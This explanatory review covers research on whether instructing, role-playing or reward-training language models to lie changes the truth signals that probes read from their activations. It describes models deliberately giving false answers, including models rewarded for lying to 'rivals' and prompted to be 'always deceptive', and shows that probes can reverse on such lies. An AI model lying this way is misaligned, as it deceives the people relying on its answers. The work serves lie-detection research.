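# Do goals and personas change what language models internally represent as true?

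## What is an internal representation of truth, and what would it mean to change it?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and some of that text is false. Since about 2022, researchers have found that they can often tell whether a model is processing a true or a false sentence by looking only at the numbers inside the model. This raises the question of whether steering a model into saying something false also changes that internal signal, or changes only the words. The answer matters for detecting lies by looking inside a model, because this works only if whatever produced the lie leaves the signal intact.

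Experimenters steer models in six main ways.

- An instruction tells the model outright to lie or to give a wrong answer.
- A persona is a character, with its own beliefs and manner, that the model speaks as.
- A conversation can lead the model to a false position turn by turn, although no single message asks for a falsehood.
- An incentive, such as a sale to close, gives the model a reason to deceive without asking it to.
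- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the experimenter adds to the model's internal state while it runs.
- Training alters the model itself, for example by rewarding false answers or by teaching it a false belief.

### From a sentence to a truth score

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives for each token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its numbers activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that several of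 the experiments use, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Information flows only forward through the text, so in "The city of Paris is in France." the vector at "Paris" cannot reflect which country the sentence names. Most researchers therefore read the vector at the closing full stop, which can draw on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested that choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran a model on a prompt ending in a true statement about Toronto, copied single vectors from that run into a run on a false statement about Chicago, and checked whether the model's verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The vectors that mattered were at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the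 prompt, where the verdict forms. Marks and Tegmark went on to look for truth in the vectors at the last word and full stop.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes such a vector as input. A researcher collects statements with known labels, runs the model on each one, and records the activations *h* at the chosen token and layer. The researcher then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for true statements and low for false ones. To compute *w*·*h*, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. The vector *w* is the truth direction. The score rises when *h* moves along *w* and doesn't change when *h* moves at right angles to it.

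Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. A simpler method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones and uses the difference as *w*. The two methods can give different directions when another feature, such as the topic, lies along a direction that partly overlaps with truth. Logistic regression then tilts *w* away from that feature to separate the examples more cleanly, so *w* classifies them well but doesn't match the direction along which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark found that in larger models the two kinds of probe classify about equally well, but that shifting activations along the difference of means usually changes the model's answers more.

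Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the fraction of all pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. For example, if a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones the scores 0.6 and −1.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Flipping the probe's sign lowers the AUROC to 1/6, or 0.17, although the scores carry the same information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) stresses that a probe with an AUROC near 0 sorts the statements almost perfectly but in the wrong order.

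AUROC also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. If we subtract 3 from each of the five scores, the AUROC is still 0.83, but every score is now negative, so a probe with its cut-off at zero would classify all five statements as false. Detecting such a shift requires comparing the scores themselves on a scale with fixed reference points. A convenient scale puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true statement at 1. A statement's calibrated lift is the change in its score on this scale after an intervention.

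### The search for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a representation of truth without using labels. They wrote out each yes–no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and trained a probe to find a direction in the model's activations that assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. They minimised (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², where the first term pushes the probabilities to add up to one and the second pushes them away from 0.5. Averaged over five models, the probe got 71.2% of the questions right, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. The team then tried an early form of steering by putting a string of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but that of UnifiedQA, a question-answering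 model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Finding a representation of truth looked easier with labelled data. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model, while asking one of the models directly, with worked examples in the prompt, gave results barely above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on sentences negated with "not", and accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (as recounted by Herrmann and Levinstein). A classifier that handles "Paris is the capital of France" but fails on "Paris is not the capital of France" has learned something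 that only correlated with truth in its training set.

Marks and Tegmark responded by using only simple, uncontroversial statements, training probes on sentences together with their opposites, and testing them on unrelated material. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, a probe trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. In LLaMA-2-13B, they also took a direction from statements about cities and added it to the activations of false translations. This closed 85% of the gap between the model's true-or-false outputs for false and true statements. Subtracting the direction from the activations of true translations closed 97% of the gap the other way. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data closed 33% and 52%, respectively.

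Why negation had broken the earlier probes became clear a year later. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the activations of a statement as a topic average plus two truth-related parts:

*a* = *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τ* *p* *t*_P

Here *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, while the polarity-sensitive direction *t*_P reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the sum *t*_G + *t*_P. A true negated sentence differs from its topic average by *t*_G − *t*_P, so the probe gives it a score of |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|². When *t*_P is the longer vector, the probe scores true negated sentences below false ones. Training on both kinds of sentence isolates *t*_G. Bürger and colleagues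 used this direction to build a detector that separated true from false simple statements on unseen topics with 94% accuracy, and lies from honest replies in role-playing scenarios with 95%.

Bürger and colleagues examined only layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and in deeper layers the general direction dominates. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative sentences at layers 4 to 10 have an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, while probes trained the same way in the middle layers work well. So a truth probe can reverse completely even when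 nobody has steered the model and the model is not lying.

### When does a truth direction count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to output. They set four criteria, each a matter of degree. For accuracy, the truth values decoded from the model should be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. For coherence, they should be consistent, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values and rephrasing a statement doesn't change its value. For uniformity, one way of decoding should work across subjects. For use, the model's output should depend on the representation, which an experimenter can test by altering it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

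*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests all four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Large models scored well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use, and probes trained on varied data found directions that held across domains. Coherence was only moderate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little exact coherence and proposes studying the departures from it. Weak coherence matters for steering experiments because steering might change how a model represents one statement but leave its representations of related statements unchanged.

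Other recent work narrows the claim that truth directions are universal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found consistent directions only in more capable models. In those models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering and on facts supplied in the prompt. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller and colleagues corrupted the input sentences and found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable early for simple facts and much later for arithmetic or counting. They also found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction of the probe. An experiment that compares "lie to me" with no instruction therefore mixes the effect of being told to lie with the effect of being given any instruction, so it needs a harmless instruction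 as a control.

### Truth, or something that goes along with it?

Fixing the negation problem did not answer Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection. Researchers can only train a probe on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and for those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists, or believed by most Westerners. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues has the same problem, because "true in some particular imagined world" obeys the same rules of consistency as plain truth. This matters especially for personas and fiction. If a probe tracks "what a text like this one would treat as true", its score will change as soon as a story begins, and an experimenter could mistake that for a change in what the model represents as true.

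Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth probes were detecting likelihood instead of truth. The two often conflict in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most likely country. In their two negated datasets, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was −0.63 and −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance where truth and probability conflict, so the truth probes can't be detecting probability alone. However, a difference-of-means direction from the likely and unlikely text still substantially shifted LLaMA-2-13B's true/false outputs on translations. This may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in that dataset, but Marks and Tegmark left the matter open. They also acknowledged that their statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", and Bao and colleagues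 say the same of theirs.

Two-way labels are another problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe with a single true–false axis confidently classifies statements that are neither true nor false as one or the other. The probe also learns the experimenter's labels, which may differ from what the model learned in training. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further and argue that attempts to read beliefs from internal states are too fragile unless they are anchored in behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein had already argued for looking inside, because the usual ways of eliciting a person's honest opinion, such as offering a bet, don't work on a system that can't collect the winnings. The two positions overlap, since the criterion of use is itself a test of behaviour. In steering experiments,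 a change in the probe score is therefore much stronger evidence that the model's representation of truth has changed when its other answers change too.

### Lies, errors and disagreements

A model lies, in the sense used here, when it asserts a statement that it represents as false. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) has a similar working definition, on which the model must "know" the truth in some demonstrable way. An honest error lacks that knowledge. There is also an awkward case in between. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model writes word by word and cannot take words back. GPT-4, once it had "Pluto is the smallest", went on with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. A probe at the full stop may well mark such a sentence as false, although nothing before that point need have represented the whole claim. A low truth score on a false assertion is thus compatible with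 a slip as well as with a lie, and a comparison with the same model's unsteered answer helps to tell them apart. (Deception probes, which look for signs of deceiving rather than for the truth of a statement, are another approach.)

Marks and Tegmark also set aside cases of compliance. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies "Paris is in Egypt", the sentence is false, but it is what the user asked for.

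A probe and a model's output can disagree without the model lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the two in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate every time, by less than one point for GPT-J on a set of general yes–no questions and by about twenty on CREAK, a set of factual claims (71.0% against 50.4%). In most of the disagreements, either the probe or the model's answer was uncertain. Only CREAK produced many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, the pattern that earlier researchers had called deception. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. In four of six comparisons, a weighted mix of probe and answer beat the probe alone, so the output held information that the probe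 lacked.

These are two small, old models, each tested with one prompt format per dataset, and Liu and colleagues expected better prompts to change the proportions, especially on CREAK. The models also weren't given any reason to say something false. The result provides little evidence about how often a steered model lies, but the same standard of evidence should apply there. A disagreement between the probe and the output should count as a candidate lie only when both are confident and they contradict each other.

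### Four things that steering could do

In a toy example, the residual stream has only two numbers. Before steering, the first tracks whether a statement is true and the second tracks which city it is about. The true statements "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" sit at (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the false statements "Paris is in Spain" and "Rome is in Greece" sit at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The true pair averages (1, 1) and the false pair (0, 1), so the difference of means is *w* = (1, 0). With *b* = 0, every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores 0. Someone then steers the model until it asserts that Paris is in Spain.

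The steering may have changed only the output, which would make the false statement a lie by the definition above. In that case, all four points stay where they were, the probe still gives "Paris is in Spain" a score of 0, and the falsehood arises in the later computation that turns the internal representation into words.

Alternatively, the truth direction may stay fixed while a statement's score along it changes. Suppose "Paris is in France" moves to (0.2, 0) and "Paris is in Spain" to (0.9, 0), while the Rome sentences don't move. The true statements now score 0.2 and 1, the false ones score 0.9 and 0, and the AUROC is 3/4. Recomputing *w* from the new averages gives (0.15, 0), which points the same way as before. If that direction really does represent truth, the model now represents Paris as being in Spain, and its assertion is a sincere mistake.

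The direction itself may also have rotated. If the two numbers swap roles, the true statements lie at (0, 1) and (2, 1) and the false ones at (0, 0) and (2, 0). The old probe now reads the city instead of truth, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as if the model no longer represented truth at all. A new probe finds *w* = (0, 1), at 90 degrees to the old direction, and separates the statements perfectly. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures this kind of change in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, using the angle between the truth vectors with and without added context in the prompt, and their relative length.

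The information could also have become impossible to decode. If both Paris sentences land on (0.5, 0) and both Rome sentences land on (0.5, 2), no classifier of any kind can tell the true sentences from the false ones.

| Effect of the steering | True statements | False statements | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the output changes | (1, 0), (1, 2) | (0, 0), (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
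| Scores move along a fixed direction | (0.2, 0), (1, 2) | (0.9, 0), (0, 2) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The direction rotates | (0, 1), (2, 1) | (0, 0), (2, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Truth is no longer decodable | (0.5, 0), (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 0), (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the hardest to establish, because a failed linear probe shows only that this probe fails at this layer. If the true statements are at (0, 0) and (1, 2) and the false ones at (1, 0) and (0, 2), no linear probe can separate them, but a rule that treats the two cities separately can. Results can also vary by layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes truth in an ordinary, unsteered model as linearly separable in the early to middle layers and as lost, or no longer linearly separable, in later ones.

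Refitting a probe can move its boundary between true and false even when the model has not changed. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how far the boundary shifts in sixteen open models when the experimenter changes which statements count as true. Some experiments therefore use both a refitted probe and a frozen one, which is fitted once and applied to every condition.

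Even the results of both probes together can fit more than one explanation. Suppose the steering moves every true statement to 0 on the first number and every false one to 1. The old probe's AUROC is then 0 and the new probe's is 1. The model may now treat all falsehoods as true, or it may still have its facts right while the truth direction has reversed. The points are the same in both cases. The old probe may also never have measured truth, because on honest training examples the true answer is identical to the answer the task calls for, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. To distinguish between the first two explanations, an experimenter has to look at how the rest of the model uses the signal, for instance by asking the steered model whether a traveller from Madrid to Paris will cross a border.

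## What happens inside a model that is told to lie?

A direct order to lie is the easiest form of steering to study, because the experimenter knows both the true answer and the false one the model should give. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models to mark factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. The truthful prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment. The deceptive prompt described a dishonest assistant that "must always be deceptive" and asked it to assess the statement "incorrectly". The neutral prompt mentioned neither honesty nor correctness. Some of the statements were simple claims on six topics, such as which country a city is in or what symbol a chemical element has. Others were negated statements, statements joined by "and" or "or", number comparisons,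 and two collections of less tidy claims.

A perfectly obedient model would get every answer wrong under the deceptive prompt, so its accuracy would be 0%. Accuracy near 50% is ambiguous, since the model may be lying about half the statements or giving the same answer to all of them.

| Model | Simple statements, truthful prompt | Simple statements, deceptive prompt | Negated statements, deceptive prompt |
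|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95% | 49% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% | 69% |

When told to lie, only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B reversed most of their answers to simple statements, and both followed the instruction much less often when the statement contained "not". Long and colleagues chose these two models for their analysis of internal states.

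Some of the disobedience may come from how experimenters ask and score. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, found that LLaMA-2-70b-chat, when told to lie, put filler words before "true" more often than before "false", so scoring only the next token would overcount "False" answers. Starting the model's reply for it, with a phrase such as "The statement is definitely", reduced this bias. With the best prompts, accuracy was above 95% when the model was told to be honest and below 5% when it was told to lie. The team used only statements that a smaller Llama model had answered correctly and confidently, so the wrong answers are unlikely to be due to ignorance.

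### What separately trained probes can show

Long and colleagues trained probes on each layer's residual stream at the last token before the answer. Some probes used ordinary logistic regression, and others used the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues. Each prompt had its own set of probes, trained to predict the answer that the prompt called for, so a true statement was labeled "False" under the deceptive prompt.

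The probes did no better than chance in the early layers. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the general-direction probe was right 83% of the time under the truthful prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 83%, 85% and 84%. Long and colleagues concluded that a single plane in the middle layers predicts the answer each of the three prompts calls for. They inferred that when the model is told to lie, its factual signal persists and later layers merely give the opposite word a higher probability.

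The experiment can't establish this, because retraining the probe for each prompt hides any reversal of the truth direction. Suppose a single activation tracks truth, and under the truthful prompt it is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If the deceptive prompt leaves the activation unchanged, a new probe gives it a negative weight and predicts the answers the prompt calls for with 100% accuracy. If the deceptive prompt flips the activation's sign, a new probe gives it a positive weight and is just as accurate.

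A single plane that worked under all three prompts would also be evidence against the conclusion, because it would have to place a true statement on the "True" side under the truthful prompt and on the "False" side under the deceptive one. It would therefore be tracking the model's answer. If the truth direction had stayed fixed, a frozen probe would keep placing true statements on the "True" side while the model called them false. The accuracies support the more modest finding that a linear probe can tell true statements from false ones fairly well under each prompt separately.

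### Do the shifting features concern truth?

Long and colleagues also examined the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers use it because single features are often easier to interpret than single activations.

Long and colleagues averaged the feature activations for each prompt over a whole dataset and compared the averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages under the truthful and neutral prompts stayed close at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of active features in common. The average under the deceptive prompt diverged sharply from them between layers 10 and 16. Some individual features turned almost completely on or off depending on the prompt. At layer 16, for example, one of the two most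 sensitive features was active almost only under the truthful prompt. They describe these changes as a reshaping of the model's truth axis.

An average over true and false statements together is a poor measure of how the truth direction changes. If the word "dishonest" in the prompt adds the same feature to every vector, the average shifts, but the difference between true and false statements stays the same. If the representations of true and false statements swap in a balanced dataset, the truth direction reverses, but the average doesn't change. For Llama, there is also a mismatch between the autoencoders, which were trained on the base model, and the experiment, which used the instruction-tuned model.

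Jayabahu measured how far wording alone can move activations by giving Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of an instruction to tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals. Every trial included the whole instruction, but only rival trials called for a lie. At layer 4, switching from a reference wording to one of the other fourteen moved the activations by an average of 7.5% of their length, whether the speaker was an ally or a rival. From layer 16 on, all fourteen wordings moved the activations further on rival trials, and by layer 32 the averages were 36% for rivals and 24% for allies. A large part of the shift therefore occurs even when the model should answer truthfully, but from the middle layers on, part of it depends on whether the model should lie. Because all fifteen wordings ask for lies, these percentages don't measure the distance between an honest and a deceptive prompt.

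Two controls would help separate the effect of mentioning dishonesty from the effect of reversing answers. One prompt could mention deception but ask for correct answers, and another could ask for reversed answers without mentioning dishonesty, as an "opposite day" prompt does. One of the lying prompts Campbell and colleagues used was of the second kind. It told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, but they didn't use it to compare internal states.

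### Where the lie takes shape

Changing a model's internal state while it runs can show which parts produce a lie. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Lie?*, giving Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" They first used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the last layer's vectors into token predictions and applies it to earlier layers to see which token each one favours. At the formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply, the intermediate layers already favoured wrong cities such as Sydney and Melbourne.

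Huan and colleagues then set the output of chosen components to zero and measured how well the model still lied. Zeroing the small neural networks in roughly the first 15 layers, at the formatting tokens only, often made the model answer truthfully. Blocking attention showed that the formatting tokens receive information about the subject of the question around layer 10 and about the words that ask for a lie around layers 11 and 12, and that the result reaches the last token around layer 13. Zeroing 12 of the 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary error rate.

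In a model with 32 layers, this means that much of the processing behind a lie happens in the middle layers, not in a swap of words at the end. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the model represents while it lies, because zeroing the heads that carry the word "lie" has much the same effect as deleting the word from the prompt, and a model with no instruction to lie should answer correctly.

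In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) intervened on the general truth direction in Gemma-2-9B, using the deceptive prompt of Long and colleagues. They fitted the direction to layer 20 activations recorded under that prompt, and it separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Yet in a set of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 and was correct on only 40%.

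Tiwari and colleagues changed 18% of the answers by removing the whole direction from the residual stream, but under 1% by removing 16 random autoencoder features. The output therefore depends on the direction, although removing it didn't make the model honest. They also removed 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output. This changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model toward answering "True", so removing them produces more "False" answers whatever the facts are.

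The same experiments show that a probe's largest weights can be misleading about which features affect the model's answers. Removing the 16 features that lined up best with the truth direction moved the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the 16 influential ones, but changed half as many answers (6% versus 12%). These results come from one layer of one model.

### A reversal in the later layers

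Campbell and colleagues had already run the transfer test that was missing from the work with separately trained probes. They trained truth probes on the outputs of single attention heads in LLaMA-2-70b-chat under an honest prompt, then applied them unchanged under a lying prompt. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracy reaching about 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, many had accuracy as low as 10%. Probes trained directly on the lying prompt had nearly the same weights as those trained on the honest prompt in the earlier layers, and nearly opposite weights in the later ones.

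The team then copied attention head outputs from an honest run into a lying run. Copying the outputs from layers 19 to 23 at the last 25 tokens raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 heads in those layers raised it to 83% on a set of scientific facts, and the reverse operation, from a lying run into an honest one, lowered accuracy from 96% to about 20%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates that estimate around layers 19 to 23.

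The reversal is a real change in the activations, but the later heads may carry the answer the model is about to give rather than an estimate of truth. That answer matches the truth under the honest prompt and reverses under the lying one, so a probe that detects it would reverse too. Copying the 46 heads doesn't rule this out, because copying "the answer is True" would make the model honest just as copying an undistorted estimate of truth would. The opposite weights don't rule it out either, because truth and answer are negatively correlated under the lying prompt.

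### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu built a game to separate what is true from what the model answers. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag with the value 1. The user then introduces themselves as an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. In the main version, the model must reply in a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always stands for the same answer.

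Each trial has four labels:

- *Truth* is the secret bit.
- *Action* is the answer that the task calls for, which equals the bit for an ally and its opposite for a rival.
- *Token* records whether the letter for that answer comes first or second in the alphabet.
- *Emitted* is the answer the model actually gives, translated back into a bit.

If the flag is 1 and the code uses K for 1 and L for 0, an ally should get K and a rival should get L. The truth label is 1 in both trials, but the action label is 1 for the ally and 0 for the rival.

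The table shows the scores of two hypothetical probes for each of the four combinations of speaker and bit. One probe detects the bit perfectly, and the other detects the called-for answer perfectly.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer called for | Score of a bit-reading probe | Score of an answer-reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
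| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who trains only on ally trials sees only the top two rows, where the probes are indistinguishable (perfectly aliased). More ally trials wouldn't separate them, whether used for training or held out for testing. On rival trials, the bit-reading probe has an AUROC of 1 for truth and the answer-reading probe has an AUROC of 0, even though nothing about the model differs between the two cases.

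For any probe trained on ally trials, the AUROC for truth and the AUROC for the called-for answer must add up to one on rival trials. The training labels are identical, so training a "truth probe" and training an "answer probe" give the same weights and the same scores *s*. Take one rival trial *i* with bit 1 and another, *j*, with bit 0. For truth, the pair counts as correctly ordered if *s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ. For the called-for answer, the labels are swapped, so the pair counts as correctly ordered if *s*ⱼ > *s*ᵢ. Exactly one of these holds unless the scores are equal, and then each measure gets half a point. Every pair therefore contributes one point in total, and averaging over all pairs gives

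AUROC(truth) + AUROC(answer) = 1

Jayabahu checked the sum of the two scores at 751 combinations of model and layer, and it always equaled 1 to within rounding error. The labels guarantee this result, so the check confirms only that the code works. Because the scores sum to 1, "the truth probe scored 0.006" and "the answer probe scored 0.994" describe the same measurement.

### Training the probe on both roles

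The remedy is to include training trials where the truth and the answer differ. Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials, a method called mixed fitting. Both kinds of probe used the secret bit as the label and were tested on the same held-out rival trials.

In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B learned to lie from rewards. It earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for lying and lost 2 for telling the truth. If allies and rivals are equally common, always telling the truth earns an average of −0.5 points per trial, always lying earns 0.25, and telling allies the truth while lying to rivals earns 1.25. After training, the model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs,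 and the mixed-fit probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three.

Models that lied because of an instruction gave nearly the same result:

| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Mixed-fit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three runs | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
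| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Mistral gave every rival the same value regardless of the bit. That value was false on about half the trials, so the 54% figure doesn't mean that Mistral chose to lie about half the time. Its ally-trained probe didn't reverse, so perfect aliasing doesn't force a probe to follow the answer, but we can't tell from the training data alone whether the probe will follow the answer or the bit.

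At the last layer of four reward-trained models, the directions of the mixed-fit and ally-trained probes had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. If the mixed-fit probe were the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed, the angle would be 180 degrees. The bit equals the called-for answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the answer and the speaker's role reproduces that rule. A linear probe therefore can't recover the bit from the answer and role alone, so the last layer must contain something more than those two separate facts.

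Ally-trained probes also worked in earlier layers. In one Gemma run, the probe still read the bit correctly at layer 16 of 42, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.000 by layer 29. This resembles the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where probes trained on honest examples worked under the lying prompt until about layer 23. In both models, such probes work on lies in the middle layers but give reversed readings nearer the output, where information about the coming answer is most likely to interfere.

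An early comparison suggested that learned lies differ from instructed ones, but the difference probably came from how reliably each model lied. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained model and 0.985 to 0.998 on the instructed one. However, the instructed model had lied on only 74% of rival trials and answered only 90% of ally trials correctly. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both members played the game perfectly, and the probe scored 0.000 on all sixteen models.

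### Frozen and refitted probes on the same lies

Retraining a probe for each condition can itself produce a reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the fifteen wordings of the instruction, which ranged from a hint to consider whether revealing the value is wise to a demand to lie to rivals every time. The model's weights did not change, and in this version it answered with the digit itself. One method refitted a probe on the ally trials of each wording, while the other used a frozen probe trained on the ally trials of the reference wording.

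Across the other fourteen wordings, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe, which never reversed. The gap was largest with the strictest wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. How often the model lied doesn't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. Two wordings produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

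Two perfect probes can disagree this much because each refitted probe had only about 350 ally trials from which to set 4,096 weights, and many directions separate so few points without error. Directions that agree on the ally trials may disagree completely on the rival trials. A modest change in the activations can therefore lead training to a different direction.

A frozen probe can fail too. Jayabahu took a mixed-fit direction from the game with a stated bit and applied it unchanged to a version in which the model has to infer the bit. In the reward-trained Gemma, its AUROC fell to 0.282, although probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. A rotated direction would produce this pattern of a low frozen score and a high refitted one. The opposite pattern, a high frozen score and a low refitted one, appeared with the strictest Llama wording and points to a problem with the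 refitted probe.

### Is the recovered bit something the model knows?

In the main experiments, the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed-fit probe may be reading a copy of the prompt, which would not show that the model represents anything as true. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that give the number of items in two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q", so the model must compare the numbers to find the bit. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe reads the result of the comparison. A probe trained on two of the four prompt templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on.

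However, that model lied on only 55% of rival trials and gave allies the correct answer on only 73%. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie selectively about a bit it had to infer all failed. The most striking result, in which one probe scores near zero and another scores perfectly on a model that always lies, has therefore been found only for a bit contained in the prompt.

The comparison between the probes is also uneven, because mixed fitting used about 700 trials and ally fitting about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels and how much from the extra data. The score of 1.000 still shows that the bit is linearly recoverable. Mixed fitting could be hard to use for monitoring a deployed model, because it needs examples of lies with known true answers, and those may not exist for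 a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

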